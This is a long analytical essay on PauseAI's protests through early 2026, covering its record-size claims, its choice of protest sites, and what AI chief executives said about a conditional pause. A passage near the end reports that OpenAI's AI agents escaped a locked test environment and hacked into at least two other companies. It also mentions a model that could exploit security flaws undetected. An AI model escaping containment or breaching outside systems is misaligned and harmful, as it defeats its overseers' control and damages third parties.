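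Even a worldwide total of 300 would be a different achievement from getting 300 people onto the same street. Small groups in many countries show that a campaign has spread, but each needs only a few committed organisers, while a large march depends on persuading many people in and around one city to give up the same afternoon. When PauseAI has claimed that a protest was the largest, it has usually not said whether it meant the worldwide total or the turnout in one place.

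### Earlier claims to be the largest

Since 2023, PauseAI had been describing its protests as the largest. Elmore announced the October 2023 protest as "the largest AI Safety protest ever", and PauseAI said in its press release that it expected the protest to be the largest ever held for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". Both were predictions about the combined turnout at all locations. They may well have come true, since the largest earlier protest in the record had 25 people, and an average of 10 in each of seven places would have made 70.

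Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, reported that the activists were holding their "biggest protest yet". This apparently referred to the whole international protest, but the article describes only the gathering in Parliament Square, so a reader could easily have taken it to mean London alone. Nobody published a count afterwards, so there is no way to tell whether the claim would also have been true of London.

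The phrase appeared again in 2025. The page for PauseCon London advertised "our largest protest to date" at the end of the conference, and afterwards PauseAI (2025) called the DeepMind protest its "biggest protest yet". This claim was more modest because it compared the protest only with PauseAI's own. It was probably right for a crowd in one place. If each international protest counts as a single event, however, it was wrong, because the 75 people at DeepMind were fewer than the May 2024 total on almost any assumption.

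PauseAI's *PauseCon Brussels 2025* (2025) also promised the group's "biggest ever protest", when four people had signed up. Miller describes the Brussels conference of February 2026 as the next PauseCon after London, so the page was probably for an early plan that was delayed by some months. By PauseAI's own figures, the eventual protest was the group's largest to that point, and a larger one followed five days later.

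None of these claims was necessarily dishonest, since an organisation that starts with two people will often break its record and has good reason to tell supporters when it does. But PauseAI usually announced the record before anyone had arrived, and it did so again in 2026. Evans heard the host at the opening rally congratulate the crowd on joining "the largest anti-robot march ever". He counted 100 people in front of her, about as many as in Brussels that Monday.

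### What "focused exclusively on AI" leaves out

The organisers have described the King's Cross march in several ways. Before the event, PauseAI expected it to be the largest protest ever "focused exclusively on the risks of AI", and Miller used the same words in June 2026. The press release uses "focused specifically on AI" in its text and "AI safety protest" in its headline. A later PauseAI summary calls the march the largest protest focused specifically on AI safety and says that around 500 people took part.

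That last version is the weakest. The 500 was Pull the Plug's total for the whole day, and many of those people came to protest AI's present harms, so PauseAI cannot fairly count them all towards a record for "AI safety" as it normally uses the term.

Some restriction is reasonable, though, because AI plays a part in many protests that are mainly about something else. In the clearest example, the Hollywood strikes of 2023, the American writers' and actors' unions struck for about six months between them and held pickets and rallies much larger than the King's Cross march. Their main demands included limits on the use of AI, but also better pay, especially from streaming, so an actor on a picket line might have cared a great deal about AI or hardly at all.

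The same problem arises with protests against companies that sell AI to armies and police forces. In the summer of 2025, American activists demonstrated at several offices of Palantir, a data analysis company, over its work for the Israeli military and for immigration enforcement. Microsoft employees and their supporters were protesting that company's business with Israel at the time. AI was part of both disputes, but most of the protesters would presumably have objected to the same work done with ordinary software.

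Rallies against data centres are harder to classify as anti-AI protests. People often attend because of noise, water use or electricity bills, and some of them have no objection to AI itself. In July 2025, protesters in Pittsburgh gathered outside a summit on building AI data centres in Pennsylvania, but their signs were largely about corporate power and Donald Trump, who was speaking there. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a gathering in Virginia of nearly 200 activists, both Republicans and Democrats, who objected to AI as well as to data centres. That gathering could reasonably count as an anti-AI protest, but it was smaller than the London march, so including it doesn't affect the claim that the march was the largest.

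The strictest definition, a protest exclusively about the risks of AI, does not fit the march itself, because some of the speeches, such as the main one outside Meta, were hardly about AI. If the march counts despite those speeches, then a rally against an AI data centre at which people talked about water must count too.

The organisers could answer that a protest's subject depends on its purpose and its invitation, since nobody can control everything a guest speaker says. Both main groups exist to campaign about AI, and both invited people to a march about AI. PauseAI's earlier protests had also strayed from the subject. A commenter under *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* remembered that the best speaker at one outside OpenAI in early 2024 had talked about Palestine. Purpose is the more workable test, and by that test the King's Cross march was a protest about AI.

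### Possible rivals

Judging protests by their purpose also includes some that PauseAI may not have had in mind, and the strongest candidates are protests by people whose work AI threatens. After the Hollywood strikes, the American actors' union led a separate strike of video game performers, and this time AI was the central issue. The performers wanted protection against companies copying their voices and movements. If a picket line counts as a protest, a single picket of a few hundred people, which is a routine size for a large union, would have matched the London march.

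Other protests in 2025 were also solely about AI. In June, animation workers demonstrated against generative AI during the industry's main festival at Annecy in France. A Belgian association led the protest, and more than 20 European unions supported it. In July, voice actors in Mexico City demanded a law against cloning voices without consent after a public agency had used a dead colleague's voice. Attendance at both protests is unclear. Neither was about extinction, but unauthorised voice cloning is as much a risk of AI as the misinformation and job losses that speakers discussed at King's Cross.

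These protests are the main reason to doubt the claim. PauseAI knew roughly how many people had come to its own events, and few other groups were protesting about superintelligence, but it had much less reason to know the size of a picket in California or a demonstration in Mexico City. Neither its press release nor Miller's review names the previous record or explains how anyone looked for it.

No earlier protest about AI alone seems to have a reliable published count above 300. This is some evidence for the claim, because the press would probably have covered a much larger demonstration widely. It is weaker evidence that no union protest drew 300 or 400 people, since reporters might have covered one as a labour dispute without giving a number. Transformer described the march more narrowly, as the biggest AI protest to take place in the UK, which avoids most of this difficulty.

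### How far the claim holds

The march was almost certainly the largest single gathering that PauseAI had helped to organise. The lowest plausible estimate of peak attendance, 200, is twice the figure for Brussels.

The march was probably also the largest gathering of people who wanted a pause because they feared future AI, but by a smaller margin. Nobody measured how the marchers divided between the two groups. If about 150 were PauseAI supporters, they outnumbered the Brussels crowd by 50%. If only 75 were, as another marcher's estimate implies, the Brussels crowd was larger, and the crowd outside DeepMind in June 2025 may have matched them.

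The organisers' main claim is that this was the largest protest ever held anywhere about AI alone. That is probably true if strikes and pickets are excluded, but the evidence doesn't support much more certainty than that. If they are included, the claim is doubtful because of the video game performers' strike. If protests with AI as only one of their main causes also count, the claim is false, because the Hollywood strikes were far larger.

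Counting only protests that are solely about AI also leaves out a good deal of opposition to it. Many people first encounter AI as a threat to their job or as a building site near their home, and they protest about it with their union or their neighbours. A record for AI-only protests measures how many people a new kind of campaign could bring together in one place, which in February 2026 was about 300. Marches for older causes in London regularly draw tens of thousands.

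## The places the protests chose

PauseAI has protested outside companies, government buildings and international AI summits since its first year. It often wanted to influence people other than those inside. The table lists the location and intended audience of protests for which PauseAI stated a purpose.

| Date | Place | Whom the protesters addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | DeepMind, other AI companies and the public |
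| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | Governments, especially the EU, and Microsoft |
| 8 June 2023 | Parliament Square, London | Rishi Sunak, then prime minister |
| 29 June 2023 | Technology ministry, London | Rishi Sunak |
| 13 July 2023 | Foreign Office, London | The UN Security Council |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Policymakers, AI companies and summit guests |
| 13 May 2024 | 13 countries, before the Seoul summit | Policymakers, AI companies and summit guests |
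| 21 November 2024 | London | The British government |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square, before the Paris summit | The British government |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Google DeepMind |
| December 2025 | Amsterdam | The Dutch government and the company ASML |
| 23 February 2026 | European Parliament, Brussels | The EU |
| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, London | Heads of AI companies and the British government |

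### Companies from the first month

The King's Cross march targeted AI companies, as earlier protests had. In May 2023, protesters held protests outside DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft within five days of one another.

PauseAI (2023) planned the DeepMind protest to put social pressure on DeepMind and other AI companies, make the public aware of the danger and start a wider movement. The organisers hoped for up to 30 people and considered returning every week. They picked a Friday lunchtime and a Monday evening, when staff would be going in and out, and hoped to have "respectful, cooperative conversations" with them. They also planned to look for recruits that weekend at a London conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Foot (2023) reported in *Watch out! The robots are coming* that the two protesters he met stressed that DeepMind was not their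 only target.

PauseAI (2023) gave more specific reasons for choosing Microsoft. It said that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was in a race with Google and Anthropic that rewarded speed over safety, and it thought the company was in a good position to support a pause. But in the press release for the same protest, PauseAI argued that companies would not give up their competitive position voluntarily, so governments would have to impose a pause. It argued that no government would want to go first either, so it called for a summit where governments could agree on a pause.

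PauseAI has sometimes targeted companies in less obvious places. In June 2023, it advertised a protest at a Melbourne convention centre where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to speak. PauseAI says it also protested in Amsterdam in December 2025 to urge ASML and the Dutch government to stop supplying companies that are trying to build superintelligence. ASML doesn't develop AI models, but it makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and chipmakers have no real alternative to them. In theory, that makes ASML a more promising target for stopping the race than any single AI company.

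### Governments and summits

PauseAI turned to the British government in June 2023, the day after ministers announced that Britain would host the first global AI summit. PauseAI (2023) said one reason for protesting in Parliament Square was Sunak's statement that Britain was well placed to lead on AI safety. It also noted that Britain had DeepMind and an unusually large number of safety researchers. It said companies seemed to "refuse to voluntarily give up this dangerous power".

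Three weeks later PauseAI protested at the Office for AI, part of the technology ministry. Sunak had just set up a safety taskforce with £100 million, but he had also said that it should speed up Britain's AI capability. PauseAI (2023) wanted him to pause development in Britain alone, arguing that other countries would then be more likely to follow. Its Brussels press release the month before had stressed how hard a national pause would be. A British pause would have run into the problem described there, because it would have restrained DeepMind while OpenAI carried on in California.

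The Foreign Office protest in July was an appeal to the UN Security Council. Britain held the Council's rotating presidency that month, which presumably explains the location.

Summits appealed to PauseAI because they brought together the governments that would have to agree to a pause. *Global Pause AI Protest 10/21*, an announcement of the October 2023 protest, argues that competitive pressure is too strong for countries to pause individually. But the hosts did not intend to discuss a pause. PauseAI acknowledged that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, had already called a pause premature and said he did not expect "hard controls".

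Bletchley Park was also a poor place to be heard. Rowley found metal fences and roadblocks around it and could not get close enough to see the grass. Few delegates could have seen the protest, though they might have read about it. An office on a London street is much easier for protesters to reach.

When later summits took place abroad, most supporters stayed in their own countries and addressed their own governments. In November 2024, PauseAI asked British ministers to "Come back from San Francisco with a treaty". Before the Paris summit, PauseAI's *Next International Protest* complained that the agenda covered work, innovation and culture but included very little on safety. *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, the invitation to the London protest, was angrier. It accused the French government of giving in to lobbyists and asked the British government to be braver.

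By 2026 PauseAI seems to have put less effort into summit protests. For the summit in India that February, it asked supporters to sign a petition and email their policymakers. A few days later it was outside the European Parliament with a large black box, representing AI systems that nobody can see into or control. PauseAI chose the EU because it had already passed a major AI law and could start negotiations for a treaty. PauseAI's article about the Brussels events quoted Joseph Miller urging people to join the London march that Saturday. He said that speaking to policymakers was important, but that campaigners also had to show that the public was demanding action.

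### The mock trial outside DeepMind

The protest of 30 June 2025 had a much narrower purpose. PauseAI accused Google of breaking a specific promise and staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's office in Handyside Street.

Google had made the promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when it and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which no country enforced. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* relies on two of these commitments. In the first, the companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the second, they agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing the risks.

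On 25 March 2025, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model available at the time, without publishing anything about safety testing. Companies normally publish this information in a model card, a document describing what a model can do and how it performed in tests. Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental", though anyone could use it for free.

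Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune on 9 April, in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that Google had apparently broken promises it made to the American government and at summits. Google said it had tested the model before release. It did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had been involved. The model card came out a week later and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers", but it still had not named them when PauseAI compiled its timeline before the protest.

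The accusation about government involvement is stronger than the one about risk assessment. The words "if at all" would have allowed Google to keep its promise by saying that no government had tested the model, but Google did not say so. Its best defence is that the commitment set no deadline for an explanation. On risk assessment, Google had promised to assess the risks before release and said it had done so. In its timeline, PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of that commitment by publishing late and leaving out external testing.

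Later accounts overstated what Google had agreed to. PauseAI's event page, *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), reports that Google pledged "full transparency about the process". Foot's preview in the Islington Tribune, *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, describes a commitment to let independent bodies test models before release.

PauseAI accepted that the models of the day, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. It worried that companies that ignored their commitments when the risks were low would be even less likely to keep them when the risks were high. It asked Google to take steps that would not require slowing down, such as naming its outside testers and publishing a timetable for safety reports.

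The protest was on a Monday at about 5.30 pm, when office workers would be leaving. Ella Hughes, who organised it, told Loubser that Google needed "a big reminder" that the public was watching, even if politicians were not doing enough. Louis Bergman, the protester from Philadelphia, wanted AI companies to face the same regulation as a meat packer or a hairdresser, and also said that AI would probably kill everyone. Tom Bibby, who ran PauseAI's communications, said much the same, so the group had kept its larger message alongside the narrow complaint.

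After the protest, PauseAI members emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed it. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, TIME's article about the letter established that Google had not given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Some of the MPs who signed later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had helped organise.

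### Several companies in one afternoon

PauseAI had usually protested outside one company at a time, but in February 2026 it and its partners marched to three. A protest at one company is open to the reply that its rivals are just as bad, or would overtake it if it stopped. PauseAI wants all the companies to stop together, so a march past several of them fits its argument better.

Meta was the least obvious stop for PauseAI. Holly Elmore had protested outside Meta's San Francisco office in 2023, but PauseAI's London protests seem not to have targeted the company before the February 2026 march. On its event page, PauseAI asked for a promise from the heads of "the top three AI companies", meaning Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the formal demand at the end of the page covered every AI company, including Meta.

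Meta made more sense as a location for the rest of the coalition, especially Mad Youth Organise, which had already protested at the same building. Transformer noted that protesters there drew on the failings of the social media era in their chants, asking why anyone should trust the same companies with AI. People can accept that argument without having an opinion about superintelligence, and many who have never heard of PauseAI would accept it.

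The route was also an odd match for PauseAI's own campaign. Hassabis had already said that he would support a pause in principle, which PauseAI counted as "one down, two to go". The remaining two were Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, one marcher understood the official purpose of the day as getting these two to make the same statement. Yet only the first of the four stops was at Altman's company, and none was at Anthropic. Two were at Google and DeepMind, and one was at Meta.

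Neither PauseAI nor Pull the Plug appears to have explained why the march left out Anthropic's office. Anthropic had an office in Britain, which Miller describes as its second largest. The most likely explanation is distance. PauseAI advertised a walk "all around King's Cross", and if Anthropic's office was elsewhere, including it would have meant a longer march through central London or a separate protest.

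Sympathy for Anthropic is a less likely explanation. The company was in the news that week for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but PauseAI had chosen King's Cross for its march weeks earlier and named Anthropic's chief executive in its appeal. Other campaigners with similar fears were willing to protest outside Anthropic's office. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike there while Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, did the same outside DeepMind, as Trazzi explained in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Three weeks after the King's Cross march, Trazzi led nearly 200 people, including PauseAI members, through San Francisco to demand a conditional pause. Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* (2026) gives their route as Anthropic, then OpenAI, then Elon Musk's company xAI.

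### Whether protest can move a company

Maxime Fournes marched from office to office on 28 February even though he did not believe pressure would change the companies' behaviour. He preferred to protect whistleblowers and discourage people from working in AI.

His pessimism has been part of PauseAI's thinking from the start. The 2023 Brussels press release also described companies as trapped in a race. Some people who disagree with PauseAI about extinction share this pessimism. One of them, sayyesdono, thought it "completely futile" to expect technology companies to show their morality by embracing regulation, because they thrive in a system that would not let them behave differently. PauseAI blames competition and sayyesdono blames the wider economic system, but neither expects companies to stop because outsiders ask them to.

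The amount of money involved makes this more plausible. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI activism*, which considers whether activists have ever stopped a technology, objected that none of the earlier campaigns had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The commenter also doubted one of the standard success stories, the campaign against genetically modified crops in Europe, because the EU still imports many of them and allows farmers to grow one. But that campaign did limit the technology a great deal, largely through regulators and supermarkets, without having to change the seed companies' minds.

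The best evidence against Fournes comes from PauseAI's campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A couple of months after the open letter, Google gave the AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. Miller calls this notable, and the protesters had wanted this kind of change, but he does not show that they caused it. Google may have planned to share the model anyway, or it may have cared more about 60 lawmakers and a story in TIME than about a few dozen people outside its office. Even if the campaign deserves all the credit, Google gave up very little by sharing a model with government testers, compared with not building it.

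Hassabis's support for a pause in principle is weaker evidence. PauseAI presents it as the result of two years of campaigning, but he was answering a question from the journalist Emily Chang, and nothing suggests that a protest had changed his mind. His statement also committed Google to nothing unless everyone else agreed.

Those two cases suggest that a company may respond to pressure when the request is easy to meet and the company has already promised something similar. PauseAI's demand for February 2026 was at least easy to meet, because it asked chief executives for a conditional statement. A statement from all of them would still have some value, because governments often hesitate to restrict an industry they expect to resist. They would find it easier to negotiate a pause if the industry's leaders had publicly said they would accept one.

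Fournes's alternatives also have problems. Properly protecting whistleblowers generally requires legislation, so that part of his plan depends on governments too. Discouraging people from AI work is hard because it pays very well. When Foot previewed the DeepMind protest in June 2025, even the British government was offering about £200,000 for its top data science jobs. The people most easily discouraged may also be those who worry about safety, which would leave the companies with staff who worry less.

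The February march was also on the wrong day for reaching employees. The 2023 and 2025 protests outside DeepMind both included times when staff were likely to be around. The 2026 march was on a Saturday, and sayyesdono complained that "the offices were closed and nobody was about". Holding it on a Saturday made it easier for people with jobs to come, but few of the engineers Fournes hoped to persuade would have seen it.

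The company offices were mainly useful as a setting. They gave photographers recognisable names and each speaker a subject, and passers-by could tell at once what the protest was about. But much of the message was for ministers. PauseAI complained in its press release that the government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had produced no legislation or even a consultation. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarised a coalition statement addressed to the British government, although the march had not gone near a government building. In his plans for PauseAI UK, Miller imagines success as either a powerful lobby in Parliament or a march of a million people through Westminster. Both end with the prime minister opening negotiations for a pause, so it is unsurprising that marchers went to Downing Street later in 2026.

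The companies have said little. Foot could not get a comment from DeepMind in May 2023 and quoted its website instead. In June 2025 a spokesperson told the Islington Tribune that DeepMind was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society" and that it continued to develop its testing and reporting. The Tribune printed the same statement before and after the protest. The statement did not mention the Seoul commitments or whether a government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

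OpenAI declined to comment on the February march, and neither Meta nor Google seems to have responded in public. Security guards are the only people at the offices known to have answered the marchers. A guard outside DeepMind ordered Evans to move and pointed to a spot six inches behind him.

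## What the protesters asked for

The groups that marched on 28 February 2026 made different demands. PauseAI wanted the chief executive of every AI company to say that they would support a pause if everyone else paused too. Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with the power to decide, and Mad Youth Organise wanted a tax. PauseAI had sought a treaty since 2023 and hoped that this far smaller request would lead to one.

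### From a summit to a treaty

In May 2023, PauseAI asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause AI development "until we are sufficiently prepared". In its press release for the Brussels protest, PauseAI said a pause would give governments time to write laws, society time to adjust, and researchers time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It did not explain how to tell when the world was sufficiently prepared.

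The summit was held at Bletchley Park within six months, but no pause followed. Nothing suggests that British ministers called the summit in response to PauseAI, which had held only a few tiny protests when they announced it in June.

Once a summit was planned, PauseAI focused on what it should produce. For its Foreign Office protest in July, the group called for a treaty negotiated through the UN Security Council. The Council had the advantage of including both the United States and China, but either can veto its resolutions. By October, Foot reported, PauseAI was calling for a "global moratorium".

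In a version of its full proposal written after the Bletchley summit, PauseAI wanted every UN member state to sign the treaty, which would create its proposed international AI agency. Companies would need the agency's approval before training any model above a certain size, and again before releasing one. PauseAI suggested a limit of, for example, 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is not generally considered dangerous today, had 1.5 billion. A stricter rule would have stopped anyone from training a general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed.

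In November 2024, PauseAI asked British ministers for a treaty pausing frontier development "until proof of safety". Proof is a harder standard to meet than sufficient preparation. PauseAI also argued in the appeal that developers could not interpret what happens inside frontier systems and had no rigorous guarantee that people could control them. If that was right, nobody could have supplied the proof at the time, and the pause would have had no foreseeable end.

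The requests then became smaller. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, PauseAI asked governments to make safety the focus of the meeting, and that June it asked Google to keep its earlier promises. The modest demand of February 2026 continued this trend. PauseAI was probably asking for less because each summit had focused less on its concerns than the one before.

Its final aim was still an international AI Safety Agency, which Joseph Miller describes in *One year of PauseAI UK*. The agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI. Miller thinks the veto would help countries worried about missing out on the benefits to demand a fair share, and would let democracies block a system that an authoritarian state meant to use for oppression. He believes the agreement is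 enforceable because only a few companies supply the most advanced chips.

Once researchers had solved alignment, the agency would control any superhuman AI before its release and could use it to enforce the treaty. This would give one international body more power than any has ever had. The veto is only a partial safeguard, because it could block a system's release but might not stop the agency from using the system itself. PauseAI UK mostly leaves such details to other organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has drafted treaty texts.

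### A pause in principle

PauseAI presented the chief executives' statements as the first step towards that treaty. On its event page for the march, it defined support for a pause in principle as support on the conditions that every other player paused at the same time and that independent auditors checked that each company and country honoured an international treaty. A chief executive who made the statement would not have to stop anything until both conditions were met.

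At Bletchley Park in November 2023, PauseAI (2023) had already urged companies to "be vocal about supporting a pause in principle". It argued that people who sign statements saying AI could kill everyone should also show that they would prefer not to build it. Another appeal asked the summit's guests to put safety before economic growth, in words that PauseAI had also used for its international protest in October, according to *TOMORROW*. The appeal to companies was only one of several in 2023, but it became the main demand in 2026. PauseAI again pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a warning about the danger.

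Because of the conditions, a company would give up much less by making the statement than by pausing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The table shows a simple version with two companies and invented numbers. A higher number means a better result for that company.

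| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A continues | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A does better by continuing whatever company B does. If B pauses, A gets 3 by continuing and 2 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing alone. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, even though both would prefer the 2 they would get by pausing together.

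A company that promises to pause only if its rival does too avoids that risk, as long as it can tell whether the rival has really stopped. PauseAI includes auditors because without them, a company could announce a pause, keep training in secret and get the 3. With reliable auditors, either both companies pause or both continue, and both prefer to pause.

This assumes that each company would rather pause jointly than race. A company confident of winning might prefer to race, and its investors might object even to a conditional statement. A real pause would also be expensive for everyone. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

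The statement is easy to make, which also limits what it proves. An executive who expects that no treaty will ever exist can endorse one without giving anything up. Requiring every player to join gives each a veto, so a single refusal by a company or government would release the others. PauseAI accepted this weakness because it had tried asking for more and got nothing. Three weeks later, in San Francisco, Stop the AI Race asked chief executives for a firmer version, a commitment to pause under similar conditions. The novelist Robin Sloan admired this request because it was simple and the executives could conceivably agree to it.

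### What the chief executives have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate for a pause if every company and country joined in. He replied, "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, and added that it would require international collaboration. PauseAI celebrated his answer. In another session, he said that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace" so that society could get AI right.

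Hassabis answered "I think so", but others made his support sound firmer when they repeated it. PauseAI wrote on its event page that he had said he would support a pause in principle, and Real Media reported that he had "actually announced" his support. The question, as reported, included PauseAI's first condition, that everyone must join, but not its second, that auditors must check compliance. Even the safety-minded marcher, who wanted the campaign to succeed, wished Hassabis had sounded more committed.

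Still, the answer was a change of tone. Hassabis had refused to sign the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. He objected that only the signatories would have stopped, when the whole world would have to, including China, and he asked who would have monitored it. A pause in principle meets both objections, but it doesn't meet his objection that chips would keep improving during a long pause. When it ended, a gifted programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre has now. PauseAI would presumably answer that its agency would still be there to control training after the pause, but policing home computers would be far harder than policing data centres.

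Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of PauseAI's two remaining targets, had said something similar on stage at Davos. He said he "would prefer" a slower pace, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to make. He came closer to PauseAI's wording after the march.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a report saying that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing". The headline of Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* overstates this. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and said that rivals would race ahead if one company stopped. Leath (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, reported that Amodei clarified the position a week later, saying that "we should be willing to at least try", provided that all the relevant players, including geopolitical adversaries, agreed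 and that others could verify it.

Those are almost exactly PauseAI's two conditions. Amodei's statement fits the demand better than Hassabis's because Amodei raised verification himself. But he also told Leath that he did not trust China at all and did not believe it would act responsibly in a pause. Someone with that view can support a pause in principle while expecting never to have to carry one out. His distrust makes an agreement harder to reach but does not rule one out, since strict auditing is meant for parties who distrust each other.

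Altman addressed the pace of AI development in late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. He told reporters in Washington that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". On a podcast, he said that companies might have to slow development to give society time to prepare. Axios also reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

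That month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Altman did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. But OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the petition.

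The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that everyone did. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and that "they don't want a pause". The petition was therefore about building the auditors in PauseAI's second condition. That arguably matters more than another executive's promise, because no treaty can rely on monitoring that doesn't exist.

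In August, Altman told TIME that OpenAI had made "some missteps as a company", and ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported that he put safety ahead of momentum. By then OpenAI had interrupted its own training while its competitors carried on, which was harder than what PauseAI asked for. But the halt was short and addressed a particular failure. In his reported remarks from that summer, Altman did not clearly promise to back a worldwide pause under independent auditors.

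PauseAI's formal demand covered every chief executive, including those at the other companies. Real Media reported after the march that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had said in an interview that he would certainly slow AI down if he could, but that he couldn't. In that remark he expressed regret about the race but did not back an agreement to end it. Meta's chief scientist signed the July petition, but Nolan does not name Mark Zuckerberg among the signatories.

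Axios traces the industry's change of mind to AI companies' own disclosures, so it would be wrong to credit the march with these statements. The disclosures started in April with an unreleased Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws undetected for nearly two decades. PauseAI had correctly identified a request that the companies could accept, and alarming events then made them more willing to accept it.

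### What the partners wanted

PauseAI's partners asked for things that would happen in Britain. The table sets their main requests beside PauseAI's.

| Group | Request | Who would have to act | Effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Support for a pause in principle | Chief executives | None until everyone agrees to pause |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | The British government and Parliament | Depends on what the members decide |
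| Assemble | Citizens' assemblies as a general method of government | The British government and Parliament | Depends on whether they discuss AI |
| Mad Youth Organise | A tax on large technology companies to fund mental health programmes | The British government and Parliament | Little or none |

On its sign-up form, Pull the Plug asked the government to fund assemblies in which ordinary people, informed by experts, would decide how they want AI "to be used in the UK", and then to carry out the assemblies' decisions. Transformer describes the assemblies as deciding how AI should be developed. The difference matters because a British assembly could set rules for AI in schools, hospitals and workplaces, which anyone worried about present harms would value, but it could not stop OpenAI from training a model in the United States. At most, it could instruct British ministers to seek a treaty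 on that.

PauseAI wants a particular outcome, while Pull the Plug wants a fair way to decide, and an assembly that heard all the evidence could still vote against a pause. When Miller announced the march to other safety campaigners, one predicted that binding assemblies would probably be a disaster, given how often the public had been wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Another replied that assembly members hear from experts in depth and are paid for their time, and that the method works fairly well. The second argument is stronger, because a poll of uninformed people is a poor guide to what they would decide after weeks of evidence.

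There is also some reason to think an assembly would be cautious. Real Media cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which about nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gains, speed or international competition. Almost anyone would agree with those priorities in the abstract, and a pause with real drawbacks would be less popular. Still, the survey suggests that an assembly would be more likely to help PauseAI than to hurt it.

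Mad Youth Organise's tax is the most conventional of the demands and the easiest to imagine a government adopting, as Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on the revenues of large digital companies in 2020. The proposed tax would pay for treating harm that the group blames on technology companies. It would not require them to change their products, and it would neither help nor hinder a pause.

The Extinction Rebellion volunteer combined the demands into a request to "pause long enough for people to decide together what we are building", which Extinction Rebellion UK used to summarise the march. She connected this with her own movement's three demands: tell the truth, act now and decide together. Her version changes the purpose of a pause. It would end when the public had made a decision, whereas PauseAI's would end when developers knew how to build powerful AI safely. If the public decided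 to go ahead before then, the two groups would disagree about whether to end the pause.

### Two versions of the invitation

PauseAI changed its own event page before the march, and the changes show how it tried to fit into the coalition without losing its message. Judging by the number of sign-ups on each version, the title was first "March Against the Machines" and later "AI Safety March". The second version still has the old title as a heading in its text, which also suggests that PauseAI renamed the event and left the heading in place.

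The new title suited PauseAI better. Work on preventing AI catastrophes is usually called "AI safety", while "March Against the Machines" sounds hostile to technology in general, which neither main group claims to be. Pull the Plug kept the older name on its own form.

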